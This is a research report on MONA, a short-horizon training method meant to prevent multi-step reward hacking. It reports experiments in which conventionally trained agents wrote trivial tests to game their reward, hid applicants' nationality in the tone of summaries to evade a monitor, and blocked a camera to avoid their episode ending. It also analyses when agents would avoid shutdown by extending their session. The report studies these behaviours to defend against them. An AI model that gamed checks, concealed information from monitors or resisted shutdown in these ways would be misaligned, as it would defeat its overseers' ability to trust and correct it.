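A reward hack can take one step or several. A chatbot that flatters a user to get a good rating hacks its reward in one step. A multi-step hack requires at least two steps, as when an agent first weakens the checks on its work and later exploits the weakened checks. MONA targets only multi-step hacks. A step ends when the agent receives a reward or a response that it could react to, so a language agent's step is usually one turn.

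Write r₀ for the reward of the current step and r₁, r₂ and so on for the rewards of later steps. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns to choose the action that maximises

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … to the end of the episode.

With MONA it learns to maximise

r₀ + A₀,

where A₀ is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action has improved the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person, a model trained on human ratings or a hand-written rule. Overseers may think as far ahead as they like, but they must not wait to see what the action actually leads to.

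Developers need to change little in the training software. It collects whole attempts as usual, splits them into one-step episodes, adds the approval to each step's reward, and runs a standard algorithm on these episodes. Later rewards don't affect the training of earlier actions.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the future reward an expert would earn, the agent does at least as well as the expert from every state. If the approval equals the best future reward anyone could earn, the agent is optimal for the original task. The second result also shows the method's limits as a safety measure, because approval based on perfect forecasts of reward would restore every long-range incentive that the short horizon removed. The agent still has a reason to influence the overseer's judgement of the current step.

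### Testing MONA against ordinary training

The first experiment used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google language model from 2024. In two steps, the agent wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. A separate copy of the model scored the tests for being valid and correct, but not for covering the whole problem. The program's score was the share of the agent's own tests it passed, minus a penalty for length. Both training methods used the same scores and differed only in whether the program's score affected the training of the test-writing step.

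Suppose thorough tests score 1 and the program passes 70% of them, while easy tests score 0.9 and the program passes them all. The test score has a weight of 0.1. Without discounting, ordinary training adds the pass rate to the weighted test score, so it credits the first step with 0.80 for thorough tests and 1.09 for easy ones. MONA credits the first step with only the weighted test score, which is 0.10 for thorough tests and 0.09 for easy ones, so it slightly favors thorough tests.

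After about 500 training steps, the agent with ordinary training was writing trivial tests and programs that passed them without solving the problem. Its measured reward was higher than the MONA agent's, but its programs did worse on separate, high-quality tests. The researchers ran each method ten times. They had to prompt the model to act as a bad programmer so that training could improve it, and they believe this affected learning in subtle ways.

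MONA's advantage in this experiment depends on the overseer scoring thorough tests at least slightly higher than easy ones. In a podcast interview with David Lindner, one of the researchers, Filan (2025) pointed out that the two would tie if all correct tests scored the same. Lindner agreed that training would then not push the agent away from easy tests, though he doubted that the agent would start out writing them. He thought that the scoring model gave more thorough tests higher scores even though its instructions mentioned only correctness. The team did not try a version that scored only correctness.

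In the second test, the same model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. The researchers built the data so that the applicant's nationality always predicted the rewarded answer, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised summaries that mentioned nationality. A right answer scored 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that used only cash flow would average 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

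The MONA agent scored about 0.4. The agent with ordinary training scored higher without setting off the monitor, because it had learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, this agent's score fell sharply. In one experiment they accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the agent still hid the information, so the monitor's penalty probably did not cause the hiding.

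The third test is the one that resembles shutdown. On a small grid, an agent is meant to push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera watches the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. An agent that first blocks the camera can push in both boxes. Each box adds 1 to the reward and each step subtracts 0.01, so blocking the camera and pushing in the second box increases the total reward unless it takes more than 100 extra steps (this figure is original to this report). An episode lasts at most 50 steps, which is below this threshold.

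Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports the final figures from data that the original team released. With ordinary PPO training, the agent hacked the reward in 91.5% of episodes and did the task as intended in 7.7%. With MONA, the figures were 0% and 99.9%. Heath did not repeat the full training, so these figures are not an independent replication.

To check whether MONA worked only because the agent never came across the hack, Farquhar and colleagues started MONA training from an agent that always blocked the camera. The agent unlearned the behaviour in about as many steps as an untrained agent needed to learn the task. The team also tried an auction game with two language agents, but the results were inconclusive because the agents with ordinary training tried colluding and then settled into the same honest bidding as the MONA agents.

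The overseer in the grid test was unusually good, because the researchers calculated its approval from a policy that did the task exactly as intended. When they added random noise to the approval, the agent had to look more than one step ahead to do the task well. Even with a lot of noise, there were some horizons at which the agent performed well without hacking.

Heath replaced the perfect approval with approval from a simple model trained on examples. In the best run, the agent never hacked but did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. These runs lasted at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most used a single random seed. An agent that usually fails has few chances to hack, as Heath acknowledges, so the result is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

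### The shutdown choice with a short horizon

Suppose the agent in the shutdown example gives full weight to the rewards of the next h steps and none to later ones. For now there is no overseer. (The calculations here are original to this report.) It chooses as it would in an episode with γ = 1 and h turns left, so with three alternatives the probability that avoiding shutdown is optimal is

(1 − Δ/h) × 3/4

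if Δ is less than h, and 0 otherwise.

| Steps the agent counts (h) | Detour inside one step (Δ = 0) | One extra step | Five extra steps | Thirty extra steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.675 | 0.375 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 0.7425 | 0.7125 | 0.525 |

The number of extra steps the office agent needs to extend its session depends on what counts as a step. The command to extend it is thirty tokens long, so it takes thirty extra steps if each token is a step and one if each turn is a step. It takes none if a step is a subtask that both extends the session and reaches the work beyond noon. A one-step agent therefore has no incentive to extend the session in the first two cases. In the third, its incentive is as strong as that of an agent with γ = 1.

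The zeros depend on the states along the detour giving no reward. If the state just after avoiding shutdown has its own uniform random reward, the one-step agent compares that reward with the reward for shutdown and avoids shutdown for half of random goals, however many alternatives lie further on. One-step optimisation removes the incentive to avoid shutdown for the sake of later states, but it doesn't give the agent a reason to accept shutdown.

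The overseer's approval can bring back the incentive to avoid shutdown. If the overseer accurately estimates future reward at γ = 0.99, a one-step agent facing a detour of one extra step avoids shutdown with probability 0.7425, the same as the ordinary agent. If the overseer never rates extending the session above letting it close, the probability stays at 0.

### How long a step may be

Many environments have a natural step, such as a turn of dialogue or a request to a website. Farquhar and colleagues recommend keeping the step safely shorter than any in which the agent could have an unacceptably dangerous effect. That limit could be long for a weak agent but might be very short for a far superhuman one, and nobody would know exactly how short. Designers also need a step short enough to evaluate accurately.

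In the interview with Filan, Lindner says he would choose the longest step in which the agent could neither cause catastrophic harm nor set up a plan from which people couldn't recover, because longer steps let it find better strategies. For example, a research agent might work for an hour instead of a day before someone judges whether its approach is promising. He says shorter steps give the agent fewer ways to trick its overseers and less time to get into situations that they don't understand.

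In the grid experiment, the researchers varied how many steps ahead the agent planned. Longer horizons made it more likely to block the camera, but also tended to improve performance. In another version, the agent needed one, two or three boxes to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the further ahead it could plan without learning to block it. They conclude that designers can safely use longer steps when hacks are more complicated, though in practice designers won't know how complicated the simplest hack is.

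This experiment is close to a direct test of how the horizon affects shutdown avoidance, since the agent disables the thing that would end its episode. But it changes the number of steps the agent looks ahead, not the size of each step, and it uses one reward function instead of many.

A short horizon doesn't guarantee safety. An agent can stumble on the first part of a long hack because that part happens to earn immediate reward, though the researchers think this is much less dangerous than planning the whole hack. A longer horizon also doesn't always bring more reward. In an example the researchers constructed, a one-step agent earns 91 in total and a two-step agent earns −91.

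MONA doesn't address hacks that fit inside one step. In the programming test, the agent sometimes wrote a program that recognised the known tests instead of solving the problem, which the length penalty was meant to discourage. A limit of one turn also doesn't limit how much the agent can do, because a single tool call can start a program that runs for hours.

### Planning inside a step

MONA passes no reward from one step to the next, but training credits every token in a step with that step's reward, so an agent can learn to prepare early in an output for something later in it. Researchers have looked for such planning in hidden states, the lists of numbers a language model computes at each token.

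A hidden state can contain information about a later word without the model using it. *What's the plan?* (2026) counts a model as planning only if early hidden states encode a later word and the model uses this information to choose the words in between. It reports evidence of such planning for rhymes in 23 open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) proposes a similar test for rhyming couplets, in which researchers replace a hidden state with one from a run aimed at a different rhyme. If the model then tends to write the other rhyme, it was using the information.

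The newest evidence, from September 2026, concerns the choice between "a" and "an", which depends on the word that follows. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* describes a simple probe trained to predict that word from the model's hidden state at the point where it picks the article. The probe's top-five agreement with the model peaked at around 90% in late layers, well above the results for random tokens. The models seem to anticipate the next word before they write the current one, at least when grammar requires it.

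Unwritten plans over longer stretches of text look weaker. *ParaScopes* (2025) finds that hidden states at paragraph breaks in the small model Llama 3.2 3B carry about as much information as seeing the next 5 to 10 tokens, with only weak signs of longer plans. According to *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), models continuing sentences from an artificial grammar plan mainly for the next few tokens, while models trained to find paths look further ahead. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) summarises earlier studies that found little sign of lookahead in small models and a modest amount in larger ones.

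A lookahead of 5 to 10 tokens wouldn't even cover the office agent's thirty-token command. This is only mildly reassuring, because how far a model looks ahead may depend on the task and on training. *Thinking into the Future* (2026) describes a way to train models to work through several future steps internally before writing a token, which improved their results on structured puzzles such as Sudoku. More importantly, an agent that can write out its reasoning before a tool call doesn't need to keep its plan in hidden states, and all of that reasoning belongs to the same step as the call.

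Making each token a step wouldn't solve the problem. An overseer would have to judge the future usefulness of single tokens, most of which mean little alone. The model might also keep planning out of habit. Farquhar and colleagues point out that language models trained only to predict the next token already write coherent paragraphs. They also warn that a model may pursue hacks because of a character it acquired elsewhere in training, even if MONA never rewards those hacks.

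### What short steps cost

An agent that learns only actions its overseers can see the value of will miss some good strategies. The researchers' example is move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players at first thought the move was a mistake, but it turned out to be brilliant. The researchers think such a move would have been difficult or impossible to learn with MONA.

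Filan thinks this example overstates how much ability an agent loses by being trained this way. Lee considered the move for a long time, and commentators found it unusual but not foolish, so strong players might have approved it after some thought. Other discoveries by Go programs make sense to people only after they play on for about ten moves. Filan suggests training a Go program on the approval of another program that plays like a good amateur, to see how far it could surpass its overseer. Lindner liked the idea. He expects MONA agents to become significantly better than humans at some tasks, since people can often recognise a good research proposal that they wouldn't have thought of. But he doesn't claim that they would match the best results of ordinary training.

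*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), an overview of Google DeepMind's safety research, also acknowledges that short-sighted training reduces performance. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of the time, because developers could still detect and fix most hacks. They would use it where developers can't trust a monitor to catch every serious failure. They warned that ordinary training against a weak monitor could teach a capable agent to evade it, for example by disguising malicious code from a scanner.

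### When approval brings long-range aims back

MONA's protection depends on how overseers determine their approval. In a variant of the loan test, a fixed copy of the model made the decision from the agent's summary, and the researchers used the outcome as the approval. The agent still trained on one step at a time, but it learned to write summaries that led the fixed model to take nationality into account. The hack returned because the approval depended on what happened after the agent's step.

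Farquhar and colleagues describe several ways for overseers to judge an agent's action. The safest is to approve an action only if it would help the overseers finish the task themselves. They can allow more actions by judging how useful each one is given that the agent will continue the task, without seeing what the agent does next. Leaving the forecast to a prediction market is riskier, since traders may realise that a hack will earn a high reward and bet on it without telling anyone that it is a hack. If the overseers wait for the real outcome and score that, the method is ordinary reinforcement learning again.

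Filan retells a more basic objection to short-sighted training, which Richard Ngo raised in 2020. Suppose an AI is writing a book, and its overseer reads the first paragraph and imagines the finished book. She likes it, perhaps because it would sell well, and doesn't notice that it would be propaganda. By approving the paragraph, she rewards the first step of a long manipulation, even though the agent is trained on only one step.

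Lindner accepts that a manipulative policy of this kind could be optimal under MONA, but he thinks training is unlikely to find it, because training would have to reach it through small changes that each earn approval. Filan is less sure and imagines a case where each small change pleases the overseer slightly more than the last. Lindner concedes that his reply doesn't cover this case.

Lindner and Filan agree that the worst overseer is one who can foresee that an outcome will look good but not that the agent will reach it by bad means. An overseer who foresees neither has no reason to reward the plan, while one who foresees both will reject it. Lindner doubts this combination is common, except with something like a prediction market. Filan suggests it could also arise when an agent sets up a company or another program to pursue a target, since an overseer may know that the target will be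 met but not how.

The office agent's overseer could easily be in that position. Someone reviewing the command that extends the session may approve it because it lets the agent finish the expense claims, without asking whether a colleague had a reason for closing the session at noon. The agent would then learn to extend its session, one approved step at a time. Counting the random goals that favour avoiding shutdown is little help in predicting what such an agent will do, because the agent learns from what its overseers approve.
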